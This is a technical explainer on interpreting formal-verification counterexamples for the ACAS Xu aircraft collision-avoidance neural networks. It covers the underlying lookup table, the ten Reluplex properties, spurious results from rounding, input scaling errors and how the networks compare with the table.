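# Interpreting property violations and counterexamples in the ACAS Xu neural networks

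## The networks, the table behind them and the violations found

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, the generation of systems after the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xu uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to work out whether its own aircraft (the ownship) can hold its course or should turn left or right, gently or hard. An early version of ACAS Xu flew on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana in 2014.

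The designers stored the decision rule as a lookup table too large for the computers on certified aircraft, so researchers at Stanford and their partners trained neural networks to imitate it. By 2017 they had a prototype made of 45 small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that searches a network for inputs that violate a stated requirement. They wrote ten requirements for the prototype, proved most of them and found violations of two. The networks have been a standard test problem for verification tools ever since. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes a contest between such tools that still used the same ten requirements.

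When a verifier finds a violation, it returns five numbers that describe an encounter between two aircraft in which the network's output conflicts with the requirement. The fault may lie in the solver's arithmetic, the network, the table that the network imitates or the requirement itself. The five numbers are not enough to tell which, so interpreting them also takes some knowledge of how each of these came about.

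### A table of expected costs

The designers of ACAS X treat an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model in which a system moves from state to state, partly by chance and partly through the actions someone chooses, and picks up costs on the way. The state is the geometry of the encounter, the action is the advisory, and the costs fall on collisions and on disruptive alerts. Dynamic programming solves the model offline, long before any flight. For each state s and advisory a, it computes the expected cost of issuing a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards:

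Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that state s′ follows, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum runs over the next advisory a′. Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a, and the system should issue the advisory with the lowest score. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, use the opposite sign, so the highest score is best. The released networks follow the cost convention, and a reader who confuses the two will mistake the worst advisory for the best.

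The state has seven variables, five of which describe the horizontal geometry. The sixth, τ, is the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The seventh is the previous advisory, included to keep successive advisories consistent. The full solution on a grid over these variables takes hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned it by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly, leaving 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. The system uses the nearest grid point for a measurement that falls between points. The table people use to judge the networks is therefore already a coarse approximation of the full solution.

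The table is only part of the decision logic. Sensors are noisy, so ACAS Xu computes a set of weighted guesses at the true state and picks the advisory with the best weighted score. It also adjusts the scores during flight using what Julian and colleagues call online costs. One of these makes COC ("clear of conflict", the advisory to carry on) and the weak turns less attractive after a strong turn, so a strong alert does not end too early. The ten properties of 2017 concern a network's raw scores for a single exact state, before the weighting and the online costs are applied.

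### Forty-five networks in place of one table

Even the thinned table needs over 2 GB. Modern hardware can store that easily, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues say the workable size for older avionics is under 120 MB. They tried replacing the table with decision trees, but trees of up to 100 MB still changed the best advisory in more than 6% of states.

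Julian, Lopez and colleagues got better results in far less space by training a single large neural network, described in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016). Its roughly 600,000 parameters fit in 2.4 MB. The researchers' main difficulty was choosing the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Ordinary squared error treats all errors in a score alike, but the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. To make such swaps less likely, the team penalised errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse than it was or another advisory look better.

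This preserved the table's top advisory much better than the rest of its ranking. At the table's own grid points, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, while at least part of the order of the five advisories differed in 37.94%. Julian and colleagues note that training gave little incentive to keep the other advisories in order. That order matters for φ2, one of the two properties violated in 2017, because φ2 is about which advisory comes last.

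The single network was also about fifty times slower than the table, in a system that has to produce an advisory every second with up to 30 intruders around. The researchers' answer was to cut the table into 45 pieces, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and to train a small network on each. Every released network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes. Each hidden node is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum of inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. That comes to 13,305 parameters per network and roughly 600,000 for the set, which is why the whole prototype takes less than 3 MB. (The small networks in the 2018 article have 45 nodes per layer, so its error figures need not carry over exactly to the released ones.)

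Some parts of the table are hard for a small network to approximate. If the previous advisory was a turn, and straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other, the designers add a penalty to COC. The COC score therefore jumps at the edge of the region where the penalty applies, by at least 15 when the aircraft are far apart. A small network with ReLU nodes computes a continuous function, so it cannot approximate such a jump well. Julian and colleagues found large errors in the COC score along that edge, especially far from the ownship. In a later version, they trained the networks without the penalty and added it back with a formula.

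Each network takes the five remaining inputs listed below, with ranges from *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a MathWorks worked example for MATLAB.

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
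| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

The greatest distance is about ten nautical miles. Both angles run counter-clockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left.

Katz and colleagues write N(x,y) for the network for the x-th previous advisory and the y-th value of τ. The advisories, in order, are COC, weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The values of τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, are 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. N(2,9) is thus the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 100. The file names use the same order. The MathWorks file-name template reverses the two indices, but its example (3_2 for weak right and τ = 1) is correct.

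At each step, the system picks the network that matches the previous advisory and the current τ, computes the five scores and issues the advisory with the lowest score. That advisory helps determine which network the next step uses. In a MathWorks example, an intruder approaches from the left, starting 43,736 feet away and on course to hit the ownship after 100 seconds. N(1,1) gives COC at first, then weak right as the distance shrinks, then strong right, and strong left when the aircraft have almost met. This open-loop test evaluates each network output separately. Neither aircraft turns, and the previous advisory stays at COC throughout. In a closed loop, the first weak right would change the ownship's path, and the next step would use N(3,1).

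### What a verifier's verdict means

Before formal verification, confidence in the networks came from simulation, including a set of 1.5 million encounters. But the inputs are continuous, and Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulated encounters can rule out bad outputs between the tested points.

A property here has two parts: a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It tries to solve the network's equations together with the constraints that define the region and the opposite of the condition. SAT (satisfiable) means that it found a counterexample. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds for every input in the region. TIMEOUT means that the search ran out of time, which is not evidence for or against the property.

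The labels can confuse readers because SAT sounds like a good result but usually means that the property is violated. *NNV* (2020), which presents another verification tool, reverses the labels, using SAT for a safe network and UNSAT for an unsafe one.

The ReLUs make the search hard. Each is either active (it passes its sum on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once the state of all 300 is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can handle. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex lets variables temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only where repairs keep failing. On the ACAS Xu properties, the maximum depth of nested splits was 69, far below 300, though the figures for properties checked on several networks are averages.

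Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and periodically checked the accumulated rounding error, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee correct results. Even when the arithmetic is right, a SAT verdict comes with one input that violates the property and, as *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) points out, does not show how many others do.

### The ten properties and their results in 2017

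| Property | Claim | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the COC score is at most 1,500 | all 45 | proved on 41, timeout on 4 |
| φ2 | For a distant, much slower intruder, COC does not have the highest score (is not the worst advisory) | the 36 with a previous turn | violated on 35, proved on 1 |
| φ3 | With an intruder straight ahead and closing, the advisory is not COC | 42 (not N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9)) | proved |
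| φ4 | With a slower intruder straight ahead and flying away, the advisory is not COC | the same 42 | proved |
| φ5 | With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is SR | N(1,1) | proved |
| φ6 | With an intruder far enough away, the advisory is COC | N(1,1) | proved |
| φ7 | With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | N(1,9) | timeout |
| φ8 | With large vertical separation and a previous WL, the advisory is COC or WL | N(2,9) | violated |
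| φ9 | With an intruder nearby, the advisory is SL even after a previous WR | N(3,3) | proved |
| φ10 | With an intruder far away, the advisory is COC | N(4,5) | proved |

The 2017 paper interprets its two violated properties in opposite ways. It treats the φ2 violations as acceptable behaviour, because the networks tend to repeat a previous turn even when the intruder is far away, and the φ8 violation as a fault of the network, whose output did not match the lookup table. The verifier returned the same kind of result for both, a SAT verdict and five numbers, so the different interpretations depended on information from outside the verifier. The paper discusses each in only a few sentences.

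Property φ8 covers encounters at any distance in which the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right (θ between −π and −0.75π), flying almost parallel to it (ψ within 0.1 radians of zero), and both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. Property φ2 covers encounters in which the aircraft are at least 55,947.691 feet apart, the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more (about 680 knots), and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less (about 36 knots). For φ2, θ and ψ can take any value.

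The distance of 55,947.691 feet looks odd because the networks scale their inputs before using them. With the constants that MathWorks lists, it becomes exactly 0.6, and the two speed limits become 0.45 and −0.45, so someone seems to have chosen round numbers on the scaled axes. The definition doesn't tie these limits to any distance or speed that matters in air traffic, which is relevant when interpreting a counterexample near the edge of the region.

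Later tools have filled in or corrected parts of the table. ReluVal, from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), finished checking φ1 on all 45 networks and also finished φ7. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) listed φ1 as safe on all 45 but reported an input that violates φ7 on N(1,9), and a second tool, nnenum, also found this violation. φ7, which timed out in 2017, is therefore a third violated property.

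The φ2 violation count, by contrast, fell. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* reports that Reluplex's counterexamples on N(4,2) and N(5,3) came from rounding and that both networks satisfy φ2. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) likewise reports spurious φ2 counterexamples on two safe networks. If the other verdicts stand, that leaves 33 violations among the 36 networks. An exact analysis in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) found that φ2 holds on N(3,3), which would bring the number of safe networks to three.

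Totals in other papers are harder to reconcile. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* reports that φ2 fails on 34 of 45 networks, and *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* reports 43 of 45. If three networks are safe, the total can be at most 42. For φ2, it is much safer to quote a list of networks, with the tool that produced each verdict, than a total alone.

Part of the confusion comes from a change in which networks are tested. The 2017 definitions of φ3 and φ4 leave out three of the 45 networks, all with a previous advisory of COC and at least a minute until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The 2023 contest ran φ1 to φ4 on all 45, which with the six single-network properties makes 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. The 2021 study also used all 45 and found three unsafe networks for φ3 and φ4. Reluplex had proved both properties on the other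 42, so these three are presumably the ones that Katz and colleagues excluded, and nobody claimed in 2017 that the properties held for them.

### Possible explanations, in the order of checking

Given a counterexample, the cheapest checks come first:

1. The counterexample is not real. Rounding in the solver can produce one, as on N(4,2) and N(5,3), and so can a wrong scale, sign or network index. Running the five numbers through the right network settles it.
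2. The network departs from its table. This takes the prototype table itself and a lookup of the same state. If the table's output satisfies the property there and the network's does not, the cause is compression error.
3. The table breaks the property too. It may do so at the same state, in which case the network has copied it faithfully, or elsewhere in the region, in which case a perfect copy would still have failed verification.
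4. The property demands too much. No computation decides this one. Someone has to judge what a collision avoidance system ought to do in that encounter, given the previous advisory and the vertical separation.

More than one of these can hold at once. A network can fail to match its table at a state where the property is also too strict. Retraining would then remove the counterexample without making any aircraft safer.

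The danger a violation poses to an aircraft depends on how much of the input region fails, whether real encounters reach it, and whether later advisories can still correct a bad one. Bak and Tran (2022) observe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that most verification work on these networks has examined single outputs. They analyzed simulated flight and found collisions.

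## Confirming that the counterexample is real

Checking a counterexample is much easier than finding one. Katz and colleagues proved that the search is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking a counterexample for an ACAS Xu network takes only about 13,000 multiplications, which is trivial for a laptop. The check can still go wrong, mostly because of setup mistakes.

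### Running the input through the network

Some false counterexamples come from rounding. Reluplex's answer contains a value for every variable in its equations: the five inputs, two values for each of the 300 hidden nodes (before and after the ReLU) and the five outputs. The solver repeatedly rewrites these equations in steps called pivots, and a large network can need millions of pivots. Each pivot can add a small rounding error, so the equations gradually become a less accurate description of the network. The solver reports SAT when its values fit the rewritten equations, so the outputs in its answer may differ from those the network computes from the same inputs.

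Katz and colleagues tried to limit this drift. After every 5,000 pivots, their program put its current values back into the original equations and added up the mismatches. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the equations. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. But a tiny error in an early layer can grow on its way to the output. In an example from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, a node's value lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and the computer rounds it to zero. If the next weight is 1,000, the result should be between 0.00001 and 0.00002, but the computer still gets zero. ReluVal, that paper's tool, avoids this by tracking a range for each value and rounding the ends outward, so the true value stays inside.

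Other false counterexamples come from approximation. Neurify, the tool presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, replaces some ReLUs with looser linear constraints that are easier to solve. Suppose a node's weighted sum can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. When the sum is 0, a real ReLU outputs 0, but the looser constraints allow anything from 0 to 0.5, so a solution to the easier problem may be impossible in the real network. Neurify therefore runs each candidate counterexample through the real network. If the candidate doesn't violate the property, Neurify tightens the constraints and searches again.

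A reader can also check any published counterexample. The safest way is to recompute the five scores from the five inputs in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, ignoring the outputs that the verifier reported. If the result is close, repeating the calculation with exact fractions can settle it. Exact arithmetic was too slow for Reluplex's search, but it is fast enough for a single input. Katz and colleagues suggested replaying solutions in exact arithmetic as a future improvement.

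A failed replay rules out one input but does not prove that the property holds, because there may be a real counterexample elsewhere in the region. The verdict for that network goes back to unknown until a reliable verifier has covered the whole region.

### Checking the input region

An input outside the property's region is not a counterexample, however strange the network's output is. But papers don't always print the same region for the same property. In the 2017 definition of φ9, θ lies between −0.4 and −0.14, which puts the intruder ahead and slightly to the right. The appendix of *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* instead gives 0.7 to 3.141592, which puts the intruder on the left, so no input can satisfy both versions. The second range is probably a copying mistake, because it is also the range for φ10.

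Inputs at the edge of a region also need careful checking. The 2017 definitions use 3.141592 for π, so an encounter with a relative heading of exactly −π falls outside the region by less than a millionth of a radian.

It also helps to check that the input lies within the range the network was built for. The region for φ6 extends to 62,000 feet, although the networks' range ends at 60,760. S1, one of the extra properties tested with ReluVal, sets both aircraft's speeds to 10 feet per second, although the ownship's range starts at 100 feet per second. ReluVal split the S1 region into small pieces and found violations in 98,229 of them. These are real violations of S1 as written, but they show little about how the network behaves at the speeds it was meant for.

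### Units, scaling and sign

Two versions of the network files are in circulation. According to MathWorks, they have equivalent architectures and outputs, but the version in the verification competition's repository needs rescaled data. The version that MathWorks uses takes feet, radians and feet per second directly and returns scores on their original scale. For the competition version, the user has to subtract an offset from each input and divide by a scale factor. The outputs are also rescaled:

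rescaled score = (original score − 7.52) / 373.95

Property φ1 requires a COC score of at most 1,500. On the rescaled outputs, this limit becomes (1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95, or about 3.991. A COC score of 1,600, which violates φ1, becomes about 4.259.

Mixing up the two versions can hide a real violation or produce a false one. Someone who compares a rescaled output with 1,500 will find a violation only if the original score is above 560,000, so φ1 will seem to hold almost regardless of what the network does. Someone who compares an original score with 3.991 will count a harmless COC score of 100 as a violation.

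All ten properties need their inputs converted, but only φ1 also needs its output limit converted. The other nine compare scores with each other, and conversion doesn't change their order because all five scores have the same offset and scale.

Input mistakes are often easy to spot. The rescaled limits of φ2 (0.6, 0.45 and −0.45), if read in the original units, would describe an intruder 0.6 feet away with a negative speed. Mistakes in angles are harder to spot because a value such as 0.3 is valid in both versions. It means about 17 degrees in the original and 108 degrees in the rescaled version.

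The sign of the scores can also change. MATLAB's standard functions choose the class with the highest output, so the MathWorks example multiplies the final layer by −1 when it imports the networks. The best advisory then has the highest score. φ2 requires that COC not have the highest score. If someone tests this condition on the converted networks without reversing it, every input for which the network correctly advises COC will look like a violation.

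A test on an encounter with a known answer can catch many of these mistakes. In the MathWorks example with an intruder approaching from the left, the starting values are ρ = 43,736 feet, θ = π/2, ψ = −0.4296, v_own = 954.6 feet per second and v_int = 1,050 feet per second, and N(1,1) should advise COC. This test won't catch swapped network indices, since both are 1. Swapping the indices turns N(4,2) into N(2,4), which also exists, but turns N(1,9) into N(9,1), which doesn't, because there are only five previous advisories.

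### Ties and small margins

It helps to know how clearly an input violates the property. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, use a satisfaction function for this, a number that is zero or more when the output meets the condition and negative when it doesn't. For the ACAS Xu properties, a reader can calculate a similar margin from the scores:

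| Property | Margin (negative means a violation) |
| --- | --- |
| φ1 | 1,500 − COC score |
| φ2 | highest other score − COC score |
| φ3, φ4 | COC score − lowest other score |
| φ7 | lower of the SL and SR scores − lowest of the COC, WL and WR scores |
| φ8 | lowest of the WR, SL and SR scores − lower of the COC and WL scores |

A counterexample with a margin of zero may not be a real violation. The solver method that Katz and colleagues describe supports "at most" and "at least" but not strict inequalities. It would therefore check φ1 by searching for a COC score of at least 1,500, and could return an input that scores exactly 1,500, which φ1 allows. The definitions of φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ7 do not specify what happens when two advisories tie for the highest or lowest score. If COC ties with a turn for the lowest score, the advisory depends on how the software breaks ties.

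Very small margins are almost as uncertain. If the margin is negative in 32-bit arithmetic and positive in double precision, the aircraft's computer could issue either advisory. Margins also look smaller in the rescaled files, where one point of the original score is about 0.0027.

A counterexample with a small margin may not be the network's worst violation of the property, because many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers and contrast them with optimal verifiers, which return the input with the worst violation. When a counterexample has a tiny margin, an optimal verifier can show whether the same region contains a clearer one.

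### How many networks violate φ2

The 2017 count of φ2 violations was 35. Two of these, on N(4,2) and N(5,3), are spurious, which leaves 33, but later papers give 34.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* both report the correction in footnotes, but the same five researchers at Columbia University wrote both papers, so the footnotes are not independent confirmations. Neither footnote gives the false inputs or their recomputed scores, so readers have to trust the researchers' rounding explanation. The claim that the networks are safe is easier to check because anyone can run another verifier on them.

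ReluVal removed two of the original 36 networks and tested φ2 on the rest, so the 34 in its results is the number of networks tested. It is not the number of violations, because Reluplex had already proved φ2 on one network in 2017.

Katz and colleagues do not name that network. In the Columbia group's runs, Reluplex returned counterexamples on both N(4,2) and N(5,3), so the unnamed network can't be either of them if those runs gave the same results as the original ones. The most likely candidate is N(3,3), which a later exact analysis found to be safe.

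| Networks | Previous advisory and τ | Reluplex in 2017 | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N(3,3) | WR, 5 seconds | probably the one proved safe | safe |
| N(4,2) | SL, 1 second | violated | safe, counterexample spurious |
| N(5,3) | SR, 5 seconds | violated | safe, counterexample spurious |
| the other 33 | a previous turn, various | violated | no correction reported by the Columbia group |

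The Columbia group also tested a stricter property, φ12, on N(3,3). φ12 covers the same region as φ2 and requires COC to have the lowest score. If φ12 holds, φ2 holds too, unless all five scores are equal. But the results table gives only the running time for φ12, so it can't confirm that N(3,3) is safe.

Neurify's totals don't settle the count either. The tool found 141 properties satisfied and 37 violated, with no timeouts, for a total of 178 checks. That is exactly the number needed to run all fifteen of the group's properties if φ2 covers 36 networks. Subtracting the violations of φ7 and φ8 leaves 35. φ2 can account for at most 34 of these, even though 35 seems to match its 2017 count, because the same paper treats two of the 36 networks as safe. At least one of the 35 must then come from the five properties that the group added, assuming that the other 2017 proofs are correct. The totals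 would fit either 33 or 34 violations of φ2.

The figure of 34 in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* may come from the same confusion, although the paper's total of 45 networks also includes the nine with a previous advisory of COC.

### The timeouts on φ1 and φ7

The 2017 paper does not name the four networks on which Reluplex ran out of time for φ1. ReluVal later verified the property on all 45 networks in 14,603 seconds, or about four hours. When the Columbia group ran Reluplex on the same task, it had not finished after 443,560 seconds, just over five days. Neurify needed only 459 seconds. The 2021 falsification study also lists φ1 as safe, so there is no reason to treat the four timeouts as hidden violations.

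The record for φ7 is less clear, but the 2021 study and the verifier nnenum both found an input for which N(1,9) violates it. ReluVal finished the same check in 9,240 seconds and Neurify in 564, but their comparison tables give times without verdicts. The ReluVal paper claims formal guarantees for all fifteen properties, which can't mean that all fifteen hold, because N(2,9) violates one of them, φ8.

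Such an input is easier to confirm than a proof. Readers who trust the proof of φ1 are relying on the verifiers, even if several of them agree. To confirm a violation of φ7, they only need to run the five numbers through N(1,9) and check that a strong turn has the lowest score. The region covers almost every input the network can take, so there is little risk of using an input that doesn't count. (Whether the lookup table also gives a strong turn there is a separate question.)

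### The networks left out of φ3 and φ4

Some apparent violations come from testing a property on a network it wasn't meant to cover. The three unsafe networks that the 2021 study reported for φ3 and φ4 are probably an example, since the 2017 definitions exclude N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9).

The 2017 paper gives no reason for the exclusion, but the geometry suggests that the three networks were excluded because COC is a reasonable advisory there. Those networks cover situations in which the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. In φ3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and fly almost directly towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they pass each other in less than a second. In φ4, the ownship catches up with a slower intruder in roughly three to nine seconds. In both cases, if the aircraft stay on their current courses,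 one will have passed safely above the other before they lose vertical separation.

This doesn't explain why the cutoff is 60 seconds. N(1,6) covers encounters with 40 seconds until the loss of vertical separation, and the aircraft would also pass each other long before then. Yet Katz and colleagues included that network and used Reluplex to prove that it never advises COC in either region.

Anyone who finds a violation of φ3 or φ4 in a benchmark that runs all 45 networks, as the 2023 competition did, should check the network index before calling it a new failure. A counterexample on N(1,7), N(1,8) or N(1,9) can be real without contradicting anything proved in 2017.

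## Comparing the network with its lookup table

When a replay confirms a counterexample, the next step is to look up the same encounter in the table. φ8 is a good example because Katz and colleagues attributed its violation to compression error.

### The encounter in φ8

In φ8's region, the ownship has just received a WL advisory, and 100 seconds remain until the aircraft lose vertical separation. If the ownship is flying north, the intruder is between due south and south-east of it, up to 60,760 feet away and on a heading within 5.7 degrees of the ownship's. Both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second (about 355 to 710 knots). Only COC or another WL satisfies the property.

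Many of these encounters are harmless because a slower intruder falls further behind. But a faster one can close the gap by up to 600 feet per second, or 60,000 feet by the time vertical separation is lost. The region therefore also contains encounters that would end in a near mid-air collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with vertical separation lost) if neither aircraft turned.

Of the three advisories that φ8 forbids, WR and SR are more worrying than SL because they reverse the turn, towards the side where the intruder is, while SL keeps the ownship turning the same way at twice the rate. Katz and colleagues do not state which of the three their counterexample produced, or print its five inputs or its scores. Their code is online, so anyone can repeat the search, though the original took 40,102 seconds (about 11 hours) and a new one may stop at a different input.

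They report that simulations had already shown the same discrepancy with the table, and that retraining will address it. Simulations run the network directly, so rounding errors in Reluplex can't account for a discrepancy that also appeared in them.

### Whether retraining fixed it

In their 2018 article, Julian and colleagues describe three versions of the 45-network array, each trained differently. They retrained because the first version produced too many reversals (changes from a left turn to a right turn or back) in simulation. They don't report testing φ8 on any version, and they don't mention releasing the new networks. None of the three versions can be the released networks, because their layers are smaller.

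Other researchers kept using the 2017 networks. Bak and Tran were still analyzing the "early prototype" in 2022. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues tested networks with 50 nodes per layer in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) and described them as the most widely used reference implementation. If anyone has released a corrected array, it has not replaced the 2017 files as the usual test problem. A violation of φ8 in a recent paper is therefore probably the same fault that was already known.

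### Why a network departs from its table

Each small network has 13,305 parameters and must reproduce one forty-fifth of the prototype table, or about 2.7 million states with five scores each. That is roughly a thousand table entries per parameter, so some error is unavoidable, and training determines how it is distributed across the entries.

Training reduces the average error over all the states in the table, which can be low even if the network is badly wrong in a small region. Julian and colleagues report that their single large network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million. Errors were more common where the table's advisory was a turn, which the network matched 90 to 94% of the time, depending on the turn. Since the error rate was at least 6% on turns but only 2% overall, turns make up at most about a third of the table. The rest is COC, which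 covers large uniform regions that a network can learn easily.

This imbalance is probably worse for φ8's network, N(2,9), which covers the largest τ. The region in which the table's advisory is a strong turn shrinks as τ grows, because the aircraft have more vertical separation. N(2,9) therefore had few examples of strong turns to learn from, and mistakes near them would have added little to its average error. Splitting the table may also have made it less accurate. A single large network can use what it learns at τ = 80 to improve its scores at τ = 100, but N(2,9) was trained only on the states for τ = 100 with a previous WL.

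The asymmetric loss function, which gives extra weight to errors that could change the best advisory, also biases the network toward exaggerating the gap between the best advisory and the next one. The extra factor for the best advisory is four times the factor for the others, since each state has one best advisory and four others. The asymmetric loss clearly helped, since the large network matched the table's turns only 72 to 74% of the time when trained with ordinary squared error.

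Comparing raw scores will therefore show differences that the designers accepted on purpose. For φ8 it is better to compare advisories, but for φ1 the scores matter because the property limits the COC score itself. The exaggerated gaps also affect the advisories given in flight, when the system adds its online costs to the scores. Julian and colleagues found that these costs enlarged the table's strong-turn region around the ownship but changed the network's much less. Two sets of scores can therefore agree on every raw advisory and still lead to different turns in flight.

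Sharp edges in the table cause further errors, and one of them, the 4,000-foot edge of the COC penalty, runs through φ8's region. When the aircraft fly exactly parallel and the intruder is catching up, their closest distance is the sideways gap between their tracks:

closest distance = ρ · |sin θ|

Suppose the intruder is 30,000 feet away and flies at 1,000 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 700. At θ = −3.00 the closest distance is 4,234 feet, so there is no penalty. At θ = −3.02, about one degree away, it is 3,639 feet and the penalty applies. The table's COC score jumps between these two angles, so the network's smooth COC score will be wrong on at least one side of the jump. The intruder would catch up with the ownship after about 99 seconds, almost exactly when vertical separation runs out, so the advisory matters in these encounters.

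The designers may not have trained the released networks with this penalty, although they did for the first array in the 2018 article. Even if they used it for the released networks, the jump can't explain the φ8 violation by itself. An inflated COC score stops COC from being the best advisory, but φ8 still holds if WL takes its place, and is violated only if a third advisory scores better than both.

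### Looking up a state between grid points

A verifier can return any input in the region, and the input will almost never be a grid point of the table. Someone has to decide what the table's answer is for a state it doesn't contain. The choice can change the verdict, as an invented example with two neighbouring grid points and three of the five advisories shows:

| | COC score | WL score | SL score | Advisory |
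| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid point A | 0 | 4 | 10 | COC |
| Grid point B | 10 | 4 | 0 | SL |
| Average of A and B | 5 | 4 | 5 | WL |

Suppose the counterexample lies between A and B, only slightly closer to B, and the network's advisory is SL. ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, which is B, so the table's advisory is also SL and both violate φ8. If the reader instead interpolates, averaging the scores at A and B according to distance, the table's advisory is WL. The table then satisfies φ8, and the network's violation looks like a compression error. WL is not the advisory at either grid point, but it has the best average score because it is a tolerable second choice at both.

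A more cautious method uses all the grid points around the state. With five inputs, a state sits in a cell with 2⁵ = 32 corners. The reader counts a disagreement only if the network's advisory differs from the advisory at every corner. In the example, this rule accepts either COC or SL and rejects WL, the interpolated answer. Because the rule accepts the advisory at any corner, it rarely flags a network unfairly when the table's advisory changes inside the cell, but it can also miss real errors there. The evidence is strongest when all 32 corners have the same advisory and the network gives a different one.

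Nearest-point lookup is the right way to find out what an aircraft using the table would have done, but on a coarse grid the nearest point may lie outside the property's region. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used have 39 values for ψ. If these are evenly spaced, they are about 9.5 degrees apart, and only ψ = 0 falls within φ8's limit of 5.7 degrees. An intruder whose heading differs by 5 degrees is inside the region, but the lookup rounds the difference to 9.5 degrees, which is outside. The table's advisory there could break φ8's condition even if the table satisfies φ8 at every grid point.

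It therefore helps to run the network at the grid point that the lookup used as well. If the network and the table also disagree there, the cause is compression error, because the network does not reproduce the table's scores for a state in its training data. If they agree there, the original disagreement comes from the space between grid points, where the network had no training targets. In that case, the network's output and the nearest table entry are both estimates of an unknown score.

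The table can also show how much a disagreement matters. Table scores are expected costs, so the price of following the network for one step is:

extra cost = table score of the network's advisory − table score of the table's advisory

At grid point B, the extra cost of WL is 4 and that of COC is 10. An extra cost close to zero means that the network's advisory is almost as good as the table's, judged by the table's costs. The figure is only a guide, because it assumes that the aircraft follows the table from the next step on, whereas an aircraft using the network would keep following the network.

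All these methods test one state at a time. Irfan, Julian and colleagues compare whole regions in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft. They grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes and used the verifier Marabou to search each box for an input where the network's advisory was different. When it found one, they split the box into four and searched each piece, repeating this until the boxes reached a minimum size. This gave them the share of each box's volume in which the network provably matches the table.

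The boxes end at the outermost grid points that share an advisory. They leave out the gaps where the table changes from one advisory to another, since the table doesn't determine exactly where in the gap the change should happen. They also leave out some gaps where the advisory stays the same, which the researchers planned to add later. Irfan and colleagues sampled about 1% of the boxes for 45 of the networks. The median network matched the table in 99.66% of the sampled volume, and 41 of the 45 matched it in more than 95%. The worst matched it in only 67.03%. An average over the whole set would have made that network hard to notice, just as the 2% average for the prototype is a poor guide to N(2,9).

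### Agreement with the standard tables

Boniol and colleagues published a point-by-point comparison for ACAS Xu itself in 2026. For each previous advisory, they compared one network's advisory with the lookup table's, first at all states where the table's advisory is COC and then at all states where it is a turn.

| Network for a previous | Agreement where the table has COC | Agreement where the table has a turn |
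| --- | --- | --- |
| COC | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| WL | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| WR | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| SL | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| SR | 98.22% | 59.87% |

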